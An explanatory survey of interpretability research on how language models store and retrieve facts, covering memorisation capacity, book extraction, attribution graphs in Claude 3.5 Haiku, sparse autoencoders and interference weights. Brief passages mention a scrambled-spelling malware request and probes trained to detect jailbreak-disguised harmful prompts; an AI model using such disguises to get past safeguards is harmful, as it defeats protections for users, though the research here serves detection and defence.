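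## How a network looks up an athlete's sport, and how many facts its weights can hold

Causal tracing and editing show roughly which layers supply a fact, but not how the neurons in those layers turn a name into an answer. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work this out for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They isolated the part of a model that does the lookup but could not explain how it works. They came to suspect that there is little to explain, because a network that only memorises can work without intermediate steps that a person would recognise.

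The researchers studied Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 32 layers. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Athletes suit the purpose because the model has to combine both parts of a name to identify the player, since many people share the first name Michael or the surname Jordan.

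### Three stages between a name and a sport

The Google DeepMind team worked backwards from the answer. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time, at the last token of the prompt, with its output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, and let each change affect only the final scores. Few components mattered, and the important attention heads mostly took their information from the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport was already available there, as causal tracing would suggest.

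The most important head was number 20 in layer 16. The researchers combined its weights with the weights that produce the scores for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to make a probe that needed no training and read the same directions as the head. The probe picked the right sport for 98 per cent of the athletes.

The researchers then applied this probe to earlier layers and found that it was already right about 90 per cent of the time by layer 6, compared with about a third for guessing among three sports. Accuracy fell only a little either when the model saw only the name or when they replaced the outputs of all attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages. With both changes, the probe was right for 85 per cent of athletes at layer 6 and for up to 94 per cent at later layers.

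| Stage | Where it happens | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Attention layers 0 and 1 | Brings the parts of the name together at its last token |
| Lookup | MLP layers 2 to 6, at that token | Turns the joined name into a vector from which a probe can read the sport |
| Reading out | A few attention heads, chiefly in layer 16 and above | Copies the sport to the end of the prompt |

The first and third stages are simple. For two-token names, the first stage roughly adds a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The third stage reads out the sport with a single matrix multiplication. That left the lookup, which spans five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total.

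### Two explanations that failed

A single neuron can detect a full name. If is_Michael and is_Jordan are 1 when that part of the name is present and 0 otherwise, then ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. Using a separate neuron for each athlete would take more neurons than necessary, so the researchers first supposed that each athlete activates its own combination of shared neurons. In one step, these neurons would detect the name and add all the facts the model stores about the person.

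Google DeepMind tested this idea in three ways, and it failed each time. Blocking the connections between the five layers made predictions worse, especially when the blocked connections came from layer 2. If every neuron worked directly from the name, the layers would not depend on each other's results.

The researchers also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for every fact about one person. They ablated one neuron at a time and measured the effect on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his draft year, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another, except for a moderate correlation between two facts whose answers are both years.

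The third test measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its two parts would explain:

excess = response(Michael Jordan) − response(other Jordans) − response(other Michaels) + response(everyone else)

For a neuron that adds up the parts, the excess is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For one that responds only to the full name, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The researchers calculated the excess before and after each neuron applied its activation function (GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU). Among the neurons that feed the reading head, the median neuron's activation function produced about 23 per cent of the excess. The rest was already in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the names.

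The second explanation, which the researchers call "hash and lookup", gives those earlier layers a job. Since the joined name is a sum, any neuron that only adds up its inputs has to satisfy

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

A neuron that responds to the two real basketball players must then respond to at least one of the invented ones. The first layers could prevent this by mapping each full name to a vector unrelated to those of similar names, much like a hash function. Later layers would match these vectors to sports.

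The evidence was mixed. Most of the MLP layers did break up the sums, going 60 to 70 per cent of the way to removing the equality. If the early layers only scrambled their input, the sport would stay hidden until the lookup began, but a probe trained to predict the sport became more accurate fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which would not happen if they scrambled names without regard to meaning. A weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the layers scramble and look up at the same time, fits these results, but it would also fit almost any other results.

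The search did find one neuron with a recognisable role, neuron 6045 in layer 5. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89 per cent of the time. Ablating it raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links", so even this neuron was not simply a record of who plays baseball.

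Nanda and colleagues stopped after six to seven person-months and recommended treating the early layers as a black box and studying how later layers use the results. They acknowledge in a footnote that this may make it hard to verify that one has found all the facts the lookup adds. In a later review of the project, Nanda called its results "fairly negative". One weakness was having only 1,500 facts from which to work out what 50,000 neurons do.

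### Does memorisation have steps to find?

After the search failed, Google DeepMind argued that it may have been bound to fail. In pure memorisation, known answers do not help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. Knowing LeBron James's team does not help predict Donovan Mitchell's. In many real tasks, a rule of thumb gives most of the answers and the learner has to memorise the exceptions. For example, adding "s" forms the plural of most English nouns, but not of "child".

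Two invented leagues with the same eight players show the difference.

| Player | Sport in league 1 | Sport in league 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ida Larson | baseball | basketball |
| Tom Nilson | basketball | basketball |
| Ana Olson | basketball | baseball |
| Leo Hanson | baseball | basketball |
| Eva Rossi | basketball | baseball |
| Max Bruni | baseball | baseball |
| Mia Conti | baseball | baseball |
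| Sam Greco | basketball | baseball |

In league 2, "basketball if the surname ends in -son, otherwise baseball" is right for seven of the eight players. A network could compute the ending in one layer, use it in the next and store only Ana Olson separately. A researcher who found the ending in the activations would have found a real step of the calculation. In league 1, half the players in each group play each sport, so the ending is useless. (Some other pattern may fit eight rows by chance, but it would not help with a ninth player.)

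The argument is that, for a task like league 1, an intermediate value must either describe something irrelevant, such as the ending of the surname, or be an arbitrary mixture, such as "3 if LeBron James, 1 if Aaron Judge". Neither explains the answer better than the full list of names and sports does.

The athlete task in Pythia is an imperfect test of this argument because some rules of thumb apply to it. The last token of a name predicts the sport better than chance, and the name's cultural origin may also help. The researchers therefore trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, where no rule exists. They found these networks no easier to interpret, but left the experiments out of their posts because the results were uniformly negative, so outsiders have little to examine.

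The argument shows that a memorising network can do without meaningful structure, but not that training never produces any. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports structure where a plain lookup table would have been enough. The researchers made transformers memorise a graph in which many separate paths lead out from one root. They trained the models on which nodes are neighbours and on the complete paths from the root to some of the endpoints, then tested them on the paths to other endpoints.

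If the model stored neighbours in a lookup table, it would have to chain many lookups to name even the first step of a path, and learning to do this should take time that grows exponentially with the path's length. But the models succeeded on very large graphs. Although each link was arbitrary, the models had arranged the nodes' vectors into a kind of map that researchers could see. Positions on the map reflected distances in the graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training.

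This evidence comes from artificial graphs in which the facts form chains. A list of athletes and their sports has no such chains, so the Google DeepMind argument may well hold for isolated facts like these. But much of what a language model knows is linked, as Paris is to France and France to Europe, and the search for structure looks more promising there. Noroozizadeh and colleagues add that these links may limit how well anyone can edit or remove single facts.

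The memory is also hard to read because facts in a network share the same weights, whereas each row in the database table of capitals has its own place. A lack of intermediate steps can't be the whole reason, since the table has none either and anyone can read it.

### How many bits a parameter holds

Researchers can measure how densely a network stores facts without locating any of them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects and employers. Because the details are random, the researchers can calculate exactly how much information the biographies contain. A random choice among 12 months, for example, contains log₂(12) ≈ 3.58 bits.

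The probabilities a trained model gives to the right answers show how much of this information it has stored. If it gives the right month a probability of 50 per cent, it still lacks log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, so it has stored 2.58 of the month's 3.58 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits over all names and details, ignored the wording of the sentences, and divided by the number of parameters. For models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters, the best result was consistently about 2 bits per parameter.

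Storing 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 repetitions of each fact during training. With 100 repetitions, capacity was about 1 bit per parameter. When the training data contained seven parts useless text to one part useful text, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token at the start of each useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. After 1,000 repetitions, even models without MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, and a search limited to MLP layers could miss some.

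In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string 704. They then calculated how many fewer bits it takes to encode the training strings using the model's predictions, and counted that saving as memorised. The saving rose as the dataset grew, then levelled off at the model's capacity. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision goes unused.

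The two studies differ in what they count. In random strings every token counts, while a model that learns biographies also has to learn English sentences, which don't count as facts. Repetition may matter too. By Morris and colleagues' figures, a model with a million parameters is full after about 5,000 strings and would be trained on each about 400,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each fact in the biographies. Neither study tested which difference matters more. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate from quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. However, Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the model's predictions and used quantization as a separate test. Reducing the weights to 8 bits each didn't lower capacity, but reducing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

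*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter in another family of small transformers, trained on random labels.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the two main estimates give:

- 8 billion × 2 bits = 16 billion bits, or 2 GB
- 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB

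These figures assume that results from much smaller models carry over. Each invented person's details take 47.6 bits, excluding the name, so 2 GB would hold the details of about 336 million people. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on about 7 TB of text, roughly 2,000 times the larger capacity estimate. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then increasingly learned patterns that many passages share. Limited capacity thus seems to push models towards learning rules of thumb, which would give researchers more to find.

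A model can store information without being able to use it. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, a model that has seen only one wording of each biography can memorise it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about it, even after further training on such questions. If the model has seen many wordings of each biography, it can answer them.

### A memory built by formula

If trained memories are hard to take apart, researchers can try building one. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a formula that writes a list of facts directly into an MLP layer, with no training. The layer computes

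MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. In the simplest version, A and G contain random numbers. For each fact, with key k and value v, the researchers compute the neuron activations φ(k) = Ak ⊙ Gk and add the matrix vφ(k)ᵀ to B. This is a Hebbian memory, a classic design that stores pairs by adding up their products.

Querying the layer with a key z returns each stored value with a weight of roughly (k · z)², up to a constant factor, where k is the key stored with that value. Suppose the layer stores France with Paris and Italy with Rome, the keys have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A query for France then returns Paris with weight 1 and Rome with weight 0.6² = 0.36. Without the squaring, Rome would have weight 0.6. The margin is the difference between the right value's weight and the largest wrong one, here 0.64. It has to be comfortably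 above zero because the keys that attention layers produce are slightly distorted.

Storing F facts, each with F possible answers, takes F × log₂F bits. If every parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters has to grow at least in proportion to F log F. The formula is "optimal" in the sense that it achieves this growth rate when the keys and values point evenly in all directions. Counted in bits instead of parameters, it needs an extra logarithmic factor. A refined version fits the matrices to the facts by least squares. Inside a transformer, it needs 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than Nichani and colleagues' 2024 construction. Compared with layers trained in the ordinary way, it needs up to three times as many parameters inside a transformer and 6 to 10 times as many when tested alone.

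The researchers can also edit such layers simply, by building a new layer from the corrected list and swapping it in. They tested this on a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a fixed layer of facts about books and their authors. After changing 10 per cent of the facts, they scored the model on the new facts, the unchanged ones and rephrased questions. When the layers came from ordinary training, swapping scored 0.999 out of 1, while AlphaEdit, the best existing method they tried, scored 0.550. With layers built by formula, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best existing method scored 0.847.

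*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), which presents an earlier construction, argues that building layers can reveal principles that are hard to extract from trained weights. Garcia and colleagues explain how a layer can hold so many facts at once, but their explanation doesn't make the contents readable. In the simplest version, each neuron multiplies two random projections of the key, so it has no particular meaning, and all the facts are superimposed in B. Someone with the weights but not the list of facts can only try keys one at a time.

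Querying the memory with a key doesn't show whether that key is stored, either. Suppose France has the key (1, 0) and Italy (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6, and "Atlantis", which nobody stored, has the key (0, 1). Querying with Atlantis gives Paris weight 0 and Rome weight 0.8² = 0.64, so the layer returns Rome as the capital of Atlantis. Such accidental matches are usually weaker with more dimensions, but some value still gets the largest weight.

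Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer, including a trained one, equals a Hebbian memory of a set of examples, provided the examples activate the neurons in sufficiently varied ways. The equation holds for any examples that meet this condition, whether or not the model learned them in training, so researchers can't use it to identify the facts a trained layer has stored. Swapping works because the researchers keep the complete list of facts outside the network and know that one layer holds all of them. For Pythia, they have no complete list and don't know that any one layer holds all the facts.

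### Books that a model can recite

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token.

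Most models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first *Harry Potter* novel. Passages that the model had at least a 50 per cent chance of reproducing covered 43 per cent of the *Harry Potter* text. Coverage stayed below 0.4 per cent for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The model also produced almost the entire *Harry Potter* book when given its first few words.

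Morris and colleagues object to treating output as proof of memorisation, because a model can also produce text it has never seen, such as the answer to a sum. Cooper and colleagues tested for this with books published after the Llama models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold. In one of these books, no passage had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³ per cent. The text of *Harry Potter* must therefore be in Llama's weights in some form, which the researchers established without examining any neurons.

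The same method can't show that a book is absent from a model. Longer prompts brought out further passages from several books, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound. Where a model stores the text matters in court, because US copyright law allows judges to order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues think a model could count as one. Nobody can identify which weights hold *Harry Potter*, so such an order might have to cover the whole model.

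## Following a two-step recall inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Extraction tests can show that a text is in a model's weights, but not how the model combines what it has stored. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation. They found signs of two-step recall, in which the model recalls that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, and also of a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin.

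Nanda and colleagues had looked for the athlete lookup in individual neurons, but few of these had a recognisable role. Some researchers still trace computations through neurons, but Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used features from a learned dictionary instead.

### Learning a dictionary of features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard version of the sparse autoencoder, which learns such a dictionary. An encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions d (again leaving out a bias term):

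z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

For activations with 2,304 coordinates, they used a dictionary of 73,728 directions. Training adjusts W, b and the directions to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

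The overlapping arrows from the superposition example show what lowers this loss. With A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.5, 0.87), the activation is (0.5, 0.87) when both features are present. Let λ = 0.1.

| Dictionary entries in use | Squared error | Charge | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, at strength 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| A and B, each at strength 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One extra entry, (0.5, 0.87), at strength 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

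Training penalizes a separate entry for the combination least. If two concepts often occur together, it may therefore learn a feature for the pair, even if the model represents the two concepts separately. In the Dallas example, one of the features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "Texas" responds to text about law and government in Texas.

A transcoder has the same kind of dictionary as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) describes it as a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Researchers can use transcoders to follow a computation through the MLP layers, whereas a sparse autoencoder only describes the activations at one point.

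Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that the Dallas study used, a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is thus a sum over the features of every layer up to ℓ. The loss again has two parts:

L = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a)

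The first sum runs over layers and compares each MLP's real output y with the prediction ŷ. The second runs over features and penalizes their activity. In it, a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the norm of all its output weights, and c is a constant. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a very active feature than for a moderately active one, so it depends mostly on how many features are active. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

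### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps.

1. They replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model.
2. They run the original model on the prompt and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output. With these corrections, the replacement model's output on this prompt matches the original's exactly.
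3. They freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token attends to every other, at their values from the original run. They also freeze the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
4. They draw a node for each prompt token, active feature, error term and likely next token. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them.
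5. They prune nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and costs about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

Freezing makes each feature's contribution simple to calculate. A feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1 to that later feature's input, and its total input is the sum of all contributions. Some of that input may come from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

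Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand under labels such as "Texas". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding one graph takes a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that Lindsey and colleagues call "say a capital", because it raises the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the score of "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, the shortcut that memorisation would produce.

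Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. They suppressed the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. This weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

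The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that stood for California. Back on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have given that answer. Researchers have since made similar swaps with another tool, the Jacobian lens.

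The swap confirms that the Texas features can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the answer normally depends on them, because Ameisen and colleagues usually tried such interventions on several ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. Swaps that brought in a place other than a US state also needed stronger activation.

The shortcut, a direct edge from Dallas to Austin, is less certain than the Texas step because it could stand for several steps in Haiku, whereas the swap tested the Texas step in Haiku itself. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) used a toy model whose true computation was known, and found that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, which the usual sparsity penalties encourage. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar with the analogy "Zagreb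 is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". Separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this interaction.

The graph also doesn't explain how the model recalls each fact, since it shows the step from Dallas to Texas only as a set of edges between features. When Ameisen and colleagues traced "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in an 18-layer research model, they had the same difficulty at the player's surname as Nanda and colleagues. One feature in layer 1 already responded to the full name. Another, which they also put in the Michael Jordan group, responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

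### How the model registers a familiar name

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for signs that Haiku detects whether it has a fact. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it responds with an apology for not finding a record of him.

In the graph for Batkin, a group of "can't answer" features is active. They receive input from features that respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further. In the graph for Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both the "can't answer" features and the unfamiliar-name features.

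When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the identified circuit is probably incomplete.

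The circuit can also go wrong without any intervention. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them enough. A database with an entry for Karpathy but no papers listed would return nothing, whereas the model can give a false answer about a person because their name is familiar.

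Explaining the mistake required knowing why the "can't answer" features had stayed inactive. Attribution graphs show only active features, so the researchers had to find the inactive ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. When no such comparison is available, it is hard to tell which of the millions of inactive features matter.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model computes.

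One reason is reconstruction error. The largest transcoder for Haiku used 235 features per token on average and still had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. In one prompt, a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Haiku refused, but the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) shows that newer designs still have this problem. It scored graphs using Ameisen and colleagues' measure, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's words rather than to error terms. The best design scored 0.617 on 100 prompts, so more than a third of the influence came from error terms.

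Frozen attention leaves a different gap, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an attention head selected that word because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model chose B because of features on option B, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method on its Transformer Circuits Thread for explaining attention patterns through features and including them in the graphs.

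A graph can also match the output and still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to features in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the method works best for short stretches of a computation.

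Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the Dallas experiment on it. However, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have built their own versions of the method, including one for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Do the dictionaries contain the model's own features?

All of this depends on the dictionary. If its features were the ones the model uses, training a second dictionary on the same activations should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of what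 the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across dictionaries carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, and each has little effect. They still seem to reflect real structure, because different dictionaries find the same small group of dimensions but divide it into features differently.

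Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. They generated activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, with about 20 active at a time. Four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If real models behave like this data, a dictionary would miss rare facts in particular, even if it had a good reconstruction score.

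They then trained dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B in which some parts stayed random or close to their random starting values. These dictionaries scored almost as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted a feature's activity and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits. The result is stronger evidence against the tests than against the dictionaries. One of the restricted versions only required each direction to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point. This still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, so that version could still learn.

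Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked instead whether dictionaries are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards), and tested the classifiers on new datasets with different jailbreaks. They expected classifiers based on a few features to do better on the new datasets, because these would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

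On the new data, a linear probe on the original activations ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9 per cent of the time. A single feature could not separate the training examples. A classifier using about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse there, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

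The dictionary did help the team find a flaw in their data. One of the best features for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this difference before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. After these and other disappointing results, they made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

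In the discussion that followed, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment did not test whether the dictionary was complete or its concepts clear. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make a classifier that uses only a few features generalise better. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on several failed applications and known defects, and that a method worth the investment should have produced clear successes more easily. Marks accepted that anyone hoping for an exhaustive and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had reason to be disappointed, but he had expected only an approximate tool. An approximate tool is enough for the Dallas study, because researchers can test a suggested step in the model itself, but it is not enough for listing everything a model knows.

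### Why a graph is not a reading of the weights

The Dallas graph covers one prompt, and its features don't necessarily play the same role in others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. To describe what the model knows in general, researchers would need to find the connections between features that hold for every prompt.

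They can calculate such connections, called virtual weights, by multiplying the direction one feature writes along by the direction another reads along. But superposition squeezes many features into few dimensions, which creates connections the network doesn't need. With the three arrows 120 degrees apart, a feature that writes along A has a virtual weight of 1 to a feature that reads along A, and −0.5 to features that read along B and C. If the network needs only the first connection, the other two are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

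*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) measures these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It replaces the model's MLP layer with a transcoder and calculates all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the output scores favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Reading the weights by size would therefore suggest that the model had learned an incorrect rule.

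Turner and colleagues therefore gave each weight two other scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(a)

Here a lists the amount the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability. Suppose one virtual weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.1 per cent, and another adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 50 per cent. Their effectiveness is ½ × 9 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0045 and ½ × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the smaller weight is almost 28 times as effective.

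Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when the researchers remove the weight, so it is negative if the model does better without the weight. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful by this measure and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

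The largest weights were sometimes helpful, as in a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were to pieces of Chinese characters. But across the model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness was a better guide, since the most effective weights were helpful and at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights still included both kinds.

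Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but left too many weights to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average. Counting only the weights whose benefit is statistically clear still leaves tens of millions in the whole model, more than the original model has parameters. The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, but that is about 8 million weights for a one-layer model.

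Measuring helpfulness for every weight required too much computation even at this scale. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would shorten the list much, and think researchers need different units. For example, if the model groups tokens by language or part of speech, a few connections between those groups might replace many connections between individual tokens.

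## Reading facts from single neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because single neurons had seemed hopeless to interpret. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons from a small one-layer model on a scale of 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls both results in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field gave up on neurons too early.

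Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 23 November 2026) attributes the move away from neurons to three observations. Single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and some tasks, such as looking up an athlete's sport, seem to involve many neurons. The study tests all three. Readable neurons would have an advantage over dictionary features because they are part of the model, so researchers wouldn't have to train a second network or allow for its errors.

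### What a gated neuron computes

The MLP neurons in Geva and colleagues' 2020 study had one key and one value. Most newer models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron has two input vectors. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give the formula for the layer, which for a single neuron comes to

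a = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Here x is the vector the layer receives, and a is the neuron's activation. The neuron adds a × w_out to the residual stream. The function σ is often SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0. The first factor therefore works as a gate that lets the second one through or blocks it.

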